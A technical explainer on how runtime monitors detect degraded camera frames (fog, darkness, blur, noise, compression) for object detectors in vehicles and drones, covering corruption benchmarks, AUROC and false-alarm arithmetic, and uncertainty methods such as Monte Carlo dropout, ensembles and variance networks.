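# Detecting degraded camera inputs for perception systems: uncertainty, density and image-quality methods

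## What a degraded camera frame is and what a monitor decides

Object detectors are neural networks that locate and label things in an image, such as cars, pedestrians, drones or runways. Vehicles, aircraft and surveillance systems run them on live camera images, which can lose information through fog, darkness, dirt, blur, noise or heavy compression. Degraded-input detection means noticing that loss while the system runs, early enough for a driver, an operator or a fallback system to act. A separate component, the monitor, usually does this because the detector's own output may not reveal the problem.

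In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) added ten levels of artificial fog to a frame from a ground camera that films drones. They tested YOLOv5m, a common real-time detector, which they had trained only on clear images. It found the drone at the two lightest levels, with falling confidence. From the third level on, it returned no box, although the drone was still in the frame. Over the whole test set, detection accuracy fell by 96% between clear air and the thickest fog. The fog levels can't be converted into metres of visibility because the artificial fog was heaviest at the centre of the picture, where most of the drones were.

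The same kind of failure can occur on a road, where an empty output is normal. In *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes, 21% of front-camera frames contain no annotated vehicle (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026). A detector that misses every car in the fog returns the same empty list as one facing an empty road, so the failure is silent, and the path-planning software cannot tell the two cases apart.

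The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving. The system relies on cameras alone and includes a "degradation detection system" meant to warn the driver when visibility is too poor. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect conditions that impaired its view or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine. The agency has not found a defect, but in March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. That analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls,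 still hitting police cars* (2026).

### What a detector outputs and what mAP measures

For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (the object's position in the image), a class label such as "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The network computes many more candidate boxes than it reports, and a fixed cut-off removes those with low confidence. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) uses a cut-off of 0.695 for a detector that finds runways in landing images. With that cut-off, a runway that scored 0.75 in clear air but 0.65 in haze would be missing from the output in haze, even though the network had computed a box for it.

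To check a detector, engineers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn, or that a simulator supplies. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Take two boxes 100 pixels square, one shifted 20 pixels sideways. They share 8,000 pixels and cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. Under the common requirement of 0.5 the detection counts as correct. Under the 0.7 that Dario and colleagues chose for runways, it counts as a false detection, and the runway counts as missed. Two ratios follow from such counts:

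precision = correct detections / all detections

recall = correct detections / all real objects

Lowering the confidence cut-off lets more boxes through, so recall rises and precision usually falls. The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is mAP, the standard accuracy measure for detectors. mAP@0.5 requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while the stricter mAP@0.5:0.95 averages the result over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) attributes the loss of accuracy in fog mainly to missed targets, with no large rise in false detections. mAP@0.5:0.95 fell further than mAP@0.5 in that study, which suggests that the remaining boxes also fit their targets less well.

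Computing mAP requires a set of annotated images, and live frames have no annotations. A running system can therefore only estimate how well its detector is doing, as Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman point out in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*.

### Where a picture loses information

Some of the loss happens before the light reaches the camera. The usual model of fog, which Panwar and colleagues apply pixel by pixel, is

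I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

Here J is the clear-air brightness of the object, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. As t shrinks, the object fades into a uniform grey. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, about 3/β. In the densest of their three fogs, visibility is 50 metres, so a car at 25 metres keeps about 22% of its contrast and a car at 100 metres about a quarter of one percent. A single fogged frame can therefore show near cars fairly well and far cars not at all. Rain and snow also reduce visibility and contrast.

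Darkness degrades a frame differently, by reducing the light that reaches the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so if a pixel collects N photons on average, its count varies by about √N. That variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons but 10% at 100, where it shows as grain. The electronics add more noise when they read out the pixel. A badly chosen exposure can also turn bright areas pure white or dark areas black, erasing the detail there.

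Several degradations arise at the lens. Dirt and water drops block part of the view, defocus spreads each point into a disc, the sun or headlights cause glare, and the corners of the picture darken. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) lists twelve degradations for driver-assistance cameras. It separates those that affect the whole picture, such as low light, from those that affect one region, such as glare or a blocked patch of lens.

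Motion blur occurs when the camera or the object moves while the sensor is collecting light. Wischow, Gallego and colleagues (2023) explain in *Monitoring and Adapting the Physical State of a Camera for Autonomous Vehicles* that the camera's settings link blur to noise. Halving the exposure time halves the blur but also halves the light. Doubling the gain (the amplification of the signal) restores the brightness but, in the worst case they consider, doubles the noise. Their test vehicle missed motion-blurred cars at its original settings and detected more of them with a shorter exposure and a higher gain, because the detectors they tested tolerate noise better than blur. A detector can perform better on a grainier picture, which is one reason not to equate picture quality with detector performance.

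Processing also removes information from a frame. JPEG and video compression discard fine detail and add artifacts, and shrinking an image removes some of the few pixels that small objects occupy. Mild compression often leaves enough structure for detection, in Aher's judgement, whereas a blocked lens can hide a pedestrian completely.

### Degradation, novelty and failure

All of these are forms of degradation, which is a loss of visual information in the frame, regardless of what the scene shows. Three related terms are easy to confuse with degradation.

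Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the correct labels stay the same. Adding artificial fog to a clear photograph is an example, since the cars stay where they were. Covariate shift also includes changes that don't degrade the image, such as a new camera that changes the colours of every frame without losing anything. Degradation, in turn, need not be a shift, because fog removes contrast even if the detector was trained on foggy images. Levy Birkental and colleagues trained a second detector on clear and foggy images together. Its mAP@0.5:0.95 in fog was up to 0.320 higher than the first detector's, but its performance still collapsed in the thickest fog.

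Semantic novelty means that a frame shows objects or scenes absent from the training data. A frame is out-of-distribution if either its appearance or its content is unlike the training data.

Detector failure means that the detector draws a box where there is no object or draws no box around an object that is there. It depends on the detector as well as the frame, so two detectors can differ on the same image. In the Tesla case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility conditions as circumstances, such as airborne obscurants or light sources, that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Under that definition, mist does not count as reduced visibility if the system still classifies both properly. This is reasonable for a regulator concerned with crashes, but it combines a property of the image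 and a property of the software in one term.

Four cases keep them apart:

- A clean, familiar frame: cars on a dry city street at noon, for a detector that has trained on thousands of such streets and finds every car.
- A clean frame of a novel scene: the same camera and light, but a carnival float fills the road.
- A degraded frame that the detector still reads correctly, such as the drone picture at the lightest fog level.
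- A clean, familiar frame that the detector misreads. Dario and colleagues call these in-distribution errors and note that their causes are rarely possible to identify.

What a monitor should do with each depends on the monitor's purpose. The table also includes the foggy frame in which the detector no longer detects its target.

| Frame | Goal: flag degradation | Goal: flag out-of-distribution frames | Goal: flag detector failure |
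|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, familiar, read correctly | no | no | no |
| Clean, novel scene | no | yes | only if misread |
| Degraded, read correctly | yes | if training held nothing like it | no |
| Clean, familiar, misread | no | no | yes |
| Degraded, misread | yes | if training held nothing like it | yes |

A monitor that flags failure targets the wrong outputs that cause harm, but it is tied to one detector, and examples of failure are hard to collect in advance for every condition a camera may meet. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, therefore assume that no examples labelled as failures are available for training, and aim to detect degradation instead. They accept that, as the table shows, such a monitor raises alarms on some frames that the detector reads correctly and raises none on clean frames that the detector misreads.

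Engineers can also monitor operating conditions, such as whether an aircraft is within the approach path they designed the system for. Dario and colleagues ran such a check on the aircraft's recorded position and attitude. Adding blur, fog and noise to the images did not change those records, so the check could not detect the degradation.

### The monitor as a score and a threshold

In its simplest form, a monitor computes a frame score S(x), a single number for the whole image x, and raises an alarm when S(x) > τ, where τ is a fixed threshold. A higher score means the image is more suspect. The score may come from the raw image, the detector's features (the internal activations it computes from the image), the detector's final output, or a combination of these.

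Engineers can set the threshold τ without any degraded frames. Becker and colleagues score a set of clean images and choose τ so that a target share of them would raise an alarm. With 10,000 clean frames and a target of 5%, τ is the value that the 500 highest scores exceed. It then stays fixed, although a new camera may require recalibration. A 5% target is high for video because, at ten frames per second, it averages one false alarm every two seconds, while 0.1% averages one every 100 seconds. Raising τ reduces false alarms but misses more degraded frames. How many more depends on how far the scores of clean and degraded frames overlap. Researchers usually measure this overlap on artificially corrupted images and summarize it as AUROC, the probability that a degraded frame scores higher than a clean one.

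According to the review by Yatbaz and colleagues, an alarm can hand control back to a human driver or, at higher levels of automation, trigger a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a low-risk state. Both responses take time, so a correct alarm half a second before a collision is of little use. A monitor for driving therefore needs a threshold low enough to raise the alarm while the detector still works. NHTSA asks Tesla which visibility conditions its system recognizes and drives through, which it recognizes and hands over to the driver, and which it cannot recognize at all. It also asks for the delays between the appearance of an obscurity, its recognition, the alert and the disengagement.

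### Three questions that can have different answers

The older methods differ in how they compute the score, and behind each family is a plain question about the frame.

Uncertainty methods score how uncertain the detector's predictions are, for example from low confidence or from disagreement between several versions of the network. A pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van may well get a high uncertainty score, even on an ordinary street in good light, where the frame is familiar and the image is sharp. In the foggy drone frame, by contrast, the image is poor, but the detector predicts no box whose uncertainty could be scored.

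Density and distance methods test whether a frame is unusual by comparing it, or the detector's features for it, with the training images or their features. The carnival float should score as highly unusual, even if the picture is good and the detector is confident. Becker and colleagues warn that density models may also err in the other direction, rating a degraded image as more typical than a clean image of a new scene if the degraded image's fine-grained statistics happen to resemble those of the training data.

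No-reference image quality assessment scores how good an image looks without comparing it to a clean version. A dim, grainy, heavily compressed frame gets a bad score even if every car in it is large enough for the detector to find. Aher raises the reverse problem, in which a small artifact covers an important part of the image. If mud hides one pedestrian but the rest of the picture is sharp, the quality score for the whole frame may barely change.

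## How detection of degraded frames is measured

Comparing monitors requires knowing which frames lost information and how much. Real recordings seldom include this, so researchers usually make the degraded frames themselves. They take clean photographs with annotated objects, apply a corruption such as blur to a copy of each at a severity from 1 to 5, and run the monitor on the originals and the copies. A good monitor gives the copies higher scores. Both sets show the same scenes, so unusual content cannot explain the higher scores.

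The degraded copies keep the object labels of the original frames. The monitor does not use these labels, but researchers need them to measure how far a detector's mAP falls on those copies.

### Corruption suites

Most of these tests are based on ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation photographs, giving 75 test conditions. They also designed four extra corruptions, one for each family of corruptions, which later researchers use for tuning.

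| Family | Test corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG | saturation |

Each corruption imitates a defect found in real pictures. Gaussian noise imitates the effect of low light, shot noise the random arrival of photons, and impulse noise the effect of bit errors. Zoom blur appears when a camera moves quickly towards an object, and frost when ice crystals coat the lens. The severity number selects a setting in the code, such as the width of the blur or the JPEG quality.

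Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train networks on the ImageNet-C corruptions, because the test should measure how a network handles unseen corruptions. The rule matters for monitors too, since a monitor trained on the test's blur may recognize little else. A smaller problem is that ImageNet-C stores its images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also carries some compression. If the clean frames in a monitor test have not been compressed the same way, the monitor can score well by detecting JPEG artifacts.

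Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, carried the suite over to detectors. They adapted the corruptions to images of any size and applied them to Pascal VOC and COCO, two collections of everyday photographs, and to the street scenes of Cityscapes. Their measure, mean performance under corruption, averages a detector's accuracy P over every corruption c and severity s:

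mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

Dividing mean performance under corruption (mPC) by accuracy on clean images gives the share of accuracy that a detector retains on corrupted images. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, retained 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. Because detectors fail on many of the corrupted images, these images are a reasonable test for a monitor.

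Michaelis and colleagues applied every corruption at every severity to every image, which turns the 5,000 validation images of COCO into 375,000 corrupted copies. Round-robin assignment takes less computation because it gives each image only one corruption. Becker and colleagues used it in their study of monitors, keeping each image's corruption the same at all five severities. If the 5,000 images are split equally among 19 corruptions, each corruption is applied to about 263 images.

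Image-quality research has its own distortion suites, used to test whether a formula or a network rates pictures as people do. Their severity levels are meant to be roughly even steps of visible change, often near the point where a viewer first notices a difference or first objects to it. The distortions share names with those in the corruption suites but are often milder. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, applied both versions of "Gaussian blur" to COCO images. At level 1, the image-quality version produced no measurable change, while the corruption-suite version clearly altered the pixels. The paper is from the same group as the monitor study, but it tests object detectors, not monitors.

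### AUROC and two operating points

Suppose a monitor has scored ten frames, five of them clean and five degraded.

| Frames | Scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.40, 0.70 |
| Degraded | 0.30, 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC is the share of all pairs of one degraded and one clean frame in which the degraded frame scores higher, with ties counting half. Here, five degraded and five clean frames form 25 pairs. The degraded frame at 0.30 scores higher than three clean frames, those at 0.55 and 0.60 score higher than four each, and those at 0.80 and 0.90 score higher than all five. The total is 21 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%. A monitor that assigns scores at random would get about 50%, and a value far below 50% means that degraded frames usually score lower than clean ones. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

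AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a running monitor uses only one, so researchers also report the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate (FNR@95TNR). With five clean frames, a single false alarm would be a rate of 20%, so the threshold must be 0.70, the highest clean score. Only the degraded frames at 0.80 and 0.90 exceed it. The monitor misses the other three, a miss rate of 60%.

FPR@95TPR is the false-alarm rate when the threshold is set to detect at least 95% of degraded frames. With only five degraded frames, the monitor must detect all five, so the threshold has to drop just below 0.30. The clean frames at 0.40 and 0.70 then raise alarms too, which gives a false-alarm rate of 40%. Unlike the 5% threshold, this one can't be set without degraded examples.

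One unusual frame can change these numbers a lot. If the clean frame at 0.70 had scored 0.45, the AUROC would rise from 84% to 92%, and the miss rate at 5% false alarms would fall from 60% to 20%. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection would stay at 40%. The miss rate at a low false-alarm rate depends on the few clean frames with the highest scores, while the false-alarm rate at high detection depends on the degraded frames with the lowest scores. Two monitors with the same AUROC can therefore differ widely on either rate. Real tests use thousands of frames, which makes the estimates steadier, but the two rates still depend on these extreme frames.

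### Alarms per hour

At 30 frames a second, an hour of video contains 108,000 frames. If all of them are clean, a 5% false-alarm rate means 5,400 false alarms.

When some frames are degraded, the share of alarms that are correct depends on how common the degradation is. Write p for the share of degraded frames, d for the share of those that the monitor detects, and f for the false-alarm rate:

correct alarms / all alarms = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

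If 1% of the 108,000 frames are degraded (p = 1%) and the monitor detects 47% of those (d = 47%), it flags about 508 of the 1,080 degraded frames. This detection rate is realistic. In the monitor study, a score based on detector confidence missed 53% of frames at severity 5 when its false-alarm rate was 5%. At that false-alarm rate, the monitor also flags 5,346 of the 106,920 clean frames, so only 508 of its 5,854 alarms, or 8.7%, are correct.

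Even a monitor that caught every degraded frame would be right in only 17% of its alarms at the same false-alarm rate. With 47% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.5% for half of the alarms to be correct, and raising the threshold to achieve that would also lower the detection rate. AUROC does not reflect how rare degraded frames are, because it compares clean and degraded frames in pairs. For a monitor on a vehicle that mostly drives in good visibility, the miss rate at 0.1% false alarms would be more informative than the miss rate at 5%.

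### What a severity level means

Researchers usually report test results by severity level, which assumes that each level represents a fixed amount of damage. Becker and colleagues examined that assumption in their May 2026 taxonomy paper. They collected 59 degradation functions: 19 from the corruption suites, 24 from image-quality research, and 16 that model camera and system faults, such as a damaged focus motor or a bad connection between camera and computer. They applied each function at five levels to the 5,000 COCO validation images and measured how much the mAP of YOLOv10-m, a real-time detector, fell. They repeated the tests with three other detectors to check that the results were consistent.

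Having the clean original of every copy, they could also measure how much each picture had changed. One of their measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for ordinary 8-bit images is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / mean squared pixel error)

in decibels. A lower value means a stronger change, and 50 dB marks no measurable change in their results. The table gives a selection of their values.

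| Degradation | Source | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | corruption suite | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian blur | corruption suite | 27.5 | 22.9 | 20.8 |
| Gaussian blur | image quality | 50.0 | 27.4 | 21.3 |
| Gaussian noise | corruption suite | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| Saturation | corruption suite | 22.9 | 22.9 | 12.7 |
| Frost | corruption suite | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
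| Broken sensor | camera fault | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |

At severity level 3, JPEG compression changes a pixel by roughly 12 grey levels out of 255, and frost by roughly 83. The strongest JPEG compression changes pixels less than the mildest Gaussian noise. Even within one corruption, a higher severity level is not always stronger. Elastic transform is stronger at levels 1 and 2 than at any later level, and saturation is weaker at level 3 than at level 2. A monitor whose score does not rise steadily with severity level may therefore be tracking image degradation correctly.

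PSNR doesn't measure how hard an image is for a detector. Uniform brightening lowers PSNR by changing every pixel, but it leaves the outlines of cars intact. Becker and colleagues present their measurements as a description of the images and don't claim to predict detection from them. Because fog hides an object's class more often than brightness does, Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier divided each network's error on a corruption by the error of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the same corruption. AUROC figures for monitors are normally not adjusted for difficulty in this way.

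Becker and colleagues found that the corruption-suite functions generally lowered mAP more than image-quality distortions at the same level. They attribute the difference to design, because corruption suites are meant to destroy the cues that a network uses, while image-quality distortions can leave objects intact. The camera and system faults behaved differently from both, producing abrupt failures that the usual suites represent poorly. A scale from 1 to 5 has little meaning for the broken sensor in the table, for example, because the measured damage is the same at every level.

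Some of the measurements look wrong. For the image-quality version of JPEG, PSNR falls from 4.9 dB to 0.5 dB, and the last value would mean an average error of about 240 grey levels, close to turning white into black. Quantization, which reduces the number of distinct tones, shows no change at any level. Yet in the monitor study, a monitor distinguished clean images from quantized ones in the same family of distortions with an AUROC of 98% at level 1, which would be impossible if the images had not changed. If the distortion code is at fault, the error affects the mAP results for those distortions as well as the PSNR values. The mismatch between levels does not depend on these entries, since it appears within the corruption suite alone.

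The paper also notes that keeping the labels is a mistake for elastic transform, which stretches and squeezes parts of the picture without moving the annotated boxes. Part of the measured drop in mAP then comes from boxes that no longer fit their objects. The mismatch doesn't affect the monitor's AUROC, so any comparison of mAP and AUROC should treat elastic transform separately.

### How a mixture hides blind spots

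Many papers report one AUROC for a mixture of corruptions. If the set of clean frames is fixed, this figure is the average of the AUROCs for the individual corruptions, weighted by the number of frames with each. A monitor that separates half of the degraded frames from the clean ones perfectly and the other half with an AUROC of 60% gets 80% overall, the same as a monitor that gets 80% on every corruption.

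A monitor that Becker and colleagues trained on artificial degradation scored 88.6% on the mixture of degradations at severity 1. It scored 99.99% on JPEG compression but only about 55%, close to guessing, on spatter and on brightness. Spatter imitates drops or dirt on the lens, which are likely to get on a car's camera.

The choice of corruptions also affects how much each weakness counts. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines two corruptions as overlapping when networks' robustness to one correlates with their robustness to the other, and argues that robustness estimates depend heavily on which corruptions are tested. Of the 19 corruptions in the extended suite, four are noise and five are blur. The same monitor scored above 99% on all nine at severity 1, so nearly half of the mixture may have tested much the same ability. A table with one row per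 corruption avoids giving overlapping corruptions extra weight in a combined score.

### Frames in a video are not independent

The calculations so far treat frames as independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical and alarms tend to come in runs. The 1,080 degraded frames in the earlier example could all come from one 36-second stretch of spray behind a lorry. The 5,400 false alarms in a clean hour could come in short bursts throughout the drive or all within three minutes beside a blank concrete wall. The false-alarm rate is the same in both cases, but a driver could tolerate the three-minute run far more easily than the scattered bursts.

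Engineers can require several alarms in a row before the system reacts. If frames were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would have a probability of 0.05³, or 0.0125%, and would occur about 13 times an hour. Beside the concrete wall, the requirement would remove almost no false alarms, because whatever made one frame look suspect is still in view in the next. A test on unrelated photographs can't show whether a monitor's false alarms will be independent or persist from frame to frame. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor works frame by frame and that using the continuity of video would need a separate evaluation.

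Some faults are visible only across a sequence of frames. The taxonomy paper lists twelve such faults, including flicker, a lens that keeps hunting for focus, and dropped or repeated frames, but its experiments cover single images. A monitor that scores each image separately cannot detect that a camera has frozen on a clear view of an empty road, because each repeated frame is sharp.

### Artificial effects and real camera faults

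Real fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones, as the formula in the previous section shows. The fog in ImageNet-C is a random cloud pattern laid over the photograph without regard to distance, so a near car can fade as much as a far one. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Panoptic Segmentation for Automated Driving*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) criticize the fog and rain from a general image-editing library for the same reason, and add that its snowflakes are too similar in size and too evenly spread.

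Their own test set for driving scenes covers 19 degradations, most of them at three severities. It defines some weather levels in physical units, with rain at 50, 100 and 200 millimetres an hour and fog with a visibility of 600, 300 and 150 metres. It also includes mud and droplets on the lens and three forms of darkness, which they say earlier robustness research had neglected. However, most of its noise and blur still comes from the library whose weather effects they criticize.

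Most test suites add noise to the finished picture, but real sensor noise arises earlier, in the camera's raw data. It then passes through the processor that turns this data into a picture by filling in colours, suppressing noise and sharpening edges. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces RAW-Bench, which applies changes in lighting, weather effects, blur and sensor faults to the raw data. RAW-Bench leaves out errors made by the processor itself, such as a wrong white balance.

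Other faults are missing from ImageNet-C. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) reports simulations of several of them. Banding, a pattern of stripes, barely affected the detectors. With 500 dead pixels, the average precision of the worst-affected detector fell from 88% to 84%. Without demosaicing, the step that fills in the missing colours, some detectors could not process the images. Becker and colleagues also simulated the 16 camera and system faults in the taxonomy paper, applying them to ordinary COCO photographs. Neither study shows how a monitor would respond to a camera that has actually failed.

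Evidence from semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, also supports the use of artificial corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compares how methods trained on Cityscapes perform on the common corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. Average performance on the corruptions correlated very strongly with performance on the real photographs, and performance on the worst corruption correlated even more strongly. Michaelis and colleagues likewise report that detectors which improved on their corruption suite also became more robust to natural rain, snow and fog.

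Both results concern how well models do their task, and mainly how they compare with one another. A monitor instead has to separate real fog from clear air at a fixed threshold, and it could reach nearly 100% on artificial fog by recognizing the texture of the overlay. Becker and colleagues found weaker separation in natural weather than on artificial corruptions. A corruption suite can show what kinds of damage a monitor misses and which of two monitors responds better to a known kind, but a monitor's AUROC on the suite is a poor predictor of how many foggy frames it will flag on a real road.

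## Uncertainty from the object detector

An object detector already gives each box a confidence, so the simplest uncertainty score, 1 minus that confidence, needs no extra computation. A car detected with a confidence of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. But neural networks can assign high confidence to inputs far from their training data, as Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026) point out in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*. Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles therefore run several versions of the detector on the same frame and measure how much their outputs differ. Variance networks run once and predict how far off each box is likely to be.

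Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. A detector trained without images of snow may give an uncertain prediction for a snow-covered car, and training on snowy streets would help. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input itself. If blur has merged a cyclist and a lamp post into one smear, more training data will not separate them. Degradation can cause both, because fog makes a frame look unfamiliar and also removes information from it. Both are therefore relevant to a monitor for degraded frames.

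### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique. At each training step it switches off a random selection of the network's units, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on. For a detector, the procedure is:

1. Run the frame through the detector with a random selection of units switched off, and keep the boxes and class scores.
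2. Repeat with a new random selection each time, often 10 to 20 times in total.
3. Group the boxes that belong to the same object and average their scores and positions.
4. Measure the spread within each group. A wide spread means high epistemic uncertainty.

The average in step 3 is

p(y | x) ≈ (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, W_t)

where x is the frame, y the prediction, T the number of passes and W_t the weights that remain active in pass t. Ideally the average would run over every possible setting of the weights, each counted by how plausible it is given the training data. That is infeasible for a modern network. Gal and Ghahramani argued that training with dropout and a penalty on large weights approximates the distribution of plausible weights, so each random pass acts as a draw from it.

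Switching off single units has little effect in the convolutional layers of a detector, because neighbouring units carry much the same information. DropBlock, a variant for such layers, switches off whole patches of a feature map. Stochastic depth skips entire blocks of layers. It works only in networks where each block adds a correction to its input, so the input passes through unchanged when the block is skipped. Müller and colleagues tested this variant and had to fine-tune their detectors with random skipping active. With little fine-tuning, the detectors tolerated drop rates of only about 1%.

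The position of the dropout layers also affects the uncertainty estimate. *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) distinguishes four placements: in the last layer, just after the backbone (the part that extracts features), throughout the head (the part that turns features into boxes), and in the whole network. Dropout in the head alone takes less computation, but every pass then starts from the same features. If blur has removed a pedestrian from those features, dropout in the head cannot recover the missing information, and all the passes will probably miss the pedestrian.

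### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of several detectors trained separately, usually with the same design and data but different random starting weights, so their final weights differ somewhat. Their outputs tend to agree on inputs like the training data, which constrained them all in the same way, and can differ more on other inputs. But they may still agree on a degraded frame. If all the detectors learned from clear photographs that a faint grey patch is background, they will all classify a fogged car as background.

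Sharing one backbone among several heads reduces the compute an ensemble needs. Other ensembles combine different designs. *An Uncertainty Estimation Framework for Probabilistic Object Detection* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2021) pairs two detectors, Hybrid Task Cascade and Grid R-CNN, and adds dropout. On simulated video, the pair without dropout scored worse than Hybrid Task Cascade alone, so adding a second detector does not guarantee better estimates. Dropout improved the pair's score.

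### Variance networks

An ordinary detector predicts four numbers for the position of a box. A variance network also predicts a spread σ for each of the four. Annotators record where an object is, without recording how hard it was to place, so the training data contain no correct value for σ. The network has to learn it from its own errors. The usual way is to minimize the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a bell curve centred on the predicted position μ, which for an annotated position y is, apart from a constant,

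NLL = (y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The first term is large when the error is large compared with the predicted spread. The second term grows with the spread, so the loss also penalizes a network that predicts a large spread for everything.

The energy score replaces this with a comparison of random draws. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the predicted distribution, then

ES = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

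where E denotes the average over many draws. Moment matching is more direct. It keeps the ordinary loss for the position and adds |σ² − (y − μ)²|, the gap between the predicted variance and the squared error.

If the left edge of a box is 10 pixels off, the three losses take the following values for three possible spreads, with only the added term shown for moment matching.

| Predicted spread | NLL | Energy score | Moment matching |
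|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 13.2 | 8.9 | 96 |
| 10 pixels | 2.8 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 50 pixels | 3.9 | 12.5 | 2,400 |

The columns use different scales, so only the order within each column matters. All three measures are best at a spread of 10 pixels. NLL penalizes the overconfident spread of 2 far more than the overcautious spread of 50, while the other two penalize the spread of 50 more. Training with NLL is therefore more likely to produce wide spreads, so the detector's uncertainty could rise less when a frame is degraded.

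The predicted spread, σ, estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The network normally learns it only from candidate boxes that match an annotated object. If all the training images were clear, the network has not learned how much to increase σ in fog. In addition, σ does not account for objects the network fails to find.

*Stochastic-YOLO* (Azevedo, de Jong and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier example, Gaussian YOLOv3, which produced far fewer false detections than the ordinary YOLOv3 at a similar speed. This improves the detector's output but does not show how σ behaves on degraded frames.

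### Matching boxes from several passes

Different passes rarely return the same list of boxes. For example, a car may get slightly shifted boxes in three passes and none in two others. Measuring disagreement between passes therefore requires a rule for grouping the boxes that refer to the same object.

Azevedo and colleagues match boxes across ten passes of YOLOv3 before the detector discards any. YOLOv3 computes a fixed set of candidate boxes, each with its own place in a grid, so each candidate in one pass corresponds to the one in the same place in the next. They average each candidate over the ten passes before applying the confidence cut-off. Non-maximum suppression then removes any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one. They compute the spatial uncertainty from the ten positions of each corner.

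Detectors with different designs have no common list of candidates, so Lyu and colleagues match their final boxes instead. They pool the boxes from all ensemble members, group those whose IoU exceeds a threshold, and keep the most confident box in each group. In their tests, this worked better than averaging. However, their best results came from setting the spatial uncertainty to a fixed proportion of the box's width and height. This uncertainty depends only on the size of the box and can't respond to blur, even though the system uses two detectors and dropout.

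Müller and colleagues also group finished boxes, by both overlap and class. In any method of this kind, an overlap threshold that is too low merges two pedestrians walking side by side into one uncertain object, while one that is too high splits an unstable box into two groups that each look stable.

Missing boxes cause a larger problem. Suppose two of five passes find a car with a score of 0.8 and the other three return nothing. Averaging over only the two passes that found it gives 0.8 and no disagreement. If the three missing scores count as zero, the average is 0.32 and the disagreement is large. Matching candidates before the cut-off avoids this choice, because every candidate has a score in every pass.

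### What the methods cost

The most detailed speed comparison is in a TU Wien diploma thesis, *Increasing Trustworthiness of Edge AI by Adding Uncertainty Estimation to Object Detection* (Hofstätter, 2025). Hofstätter built several uncertainty estimators into YOLO11n, a small real-time detector. To limit the added computation, he shared the backbone and repeated only the classification part of the head.

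| Method | Frames per second, data-centre GPU | Frames per second, CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 715 | 21.0 |
| Ensemble of three heads | 518 | 16.2 |
| Dropout, 15 passes through the head | 213 | 6.8 |
| Evidential head | 718 | 19.0 |

The evidential head is an extra output that predicts, in the same pass, how much evidence supports the network's classification. Dropout reduced speed to about a third, even with the shared backbone.

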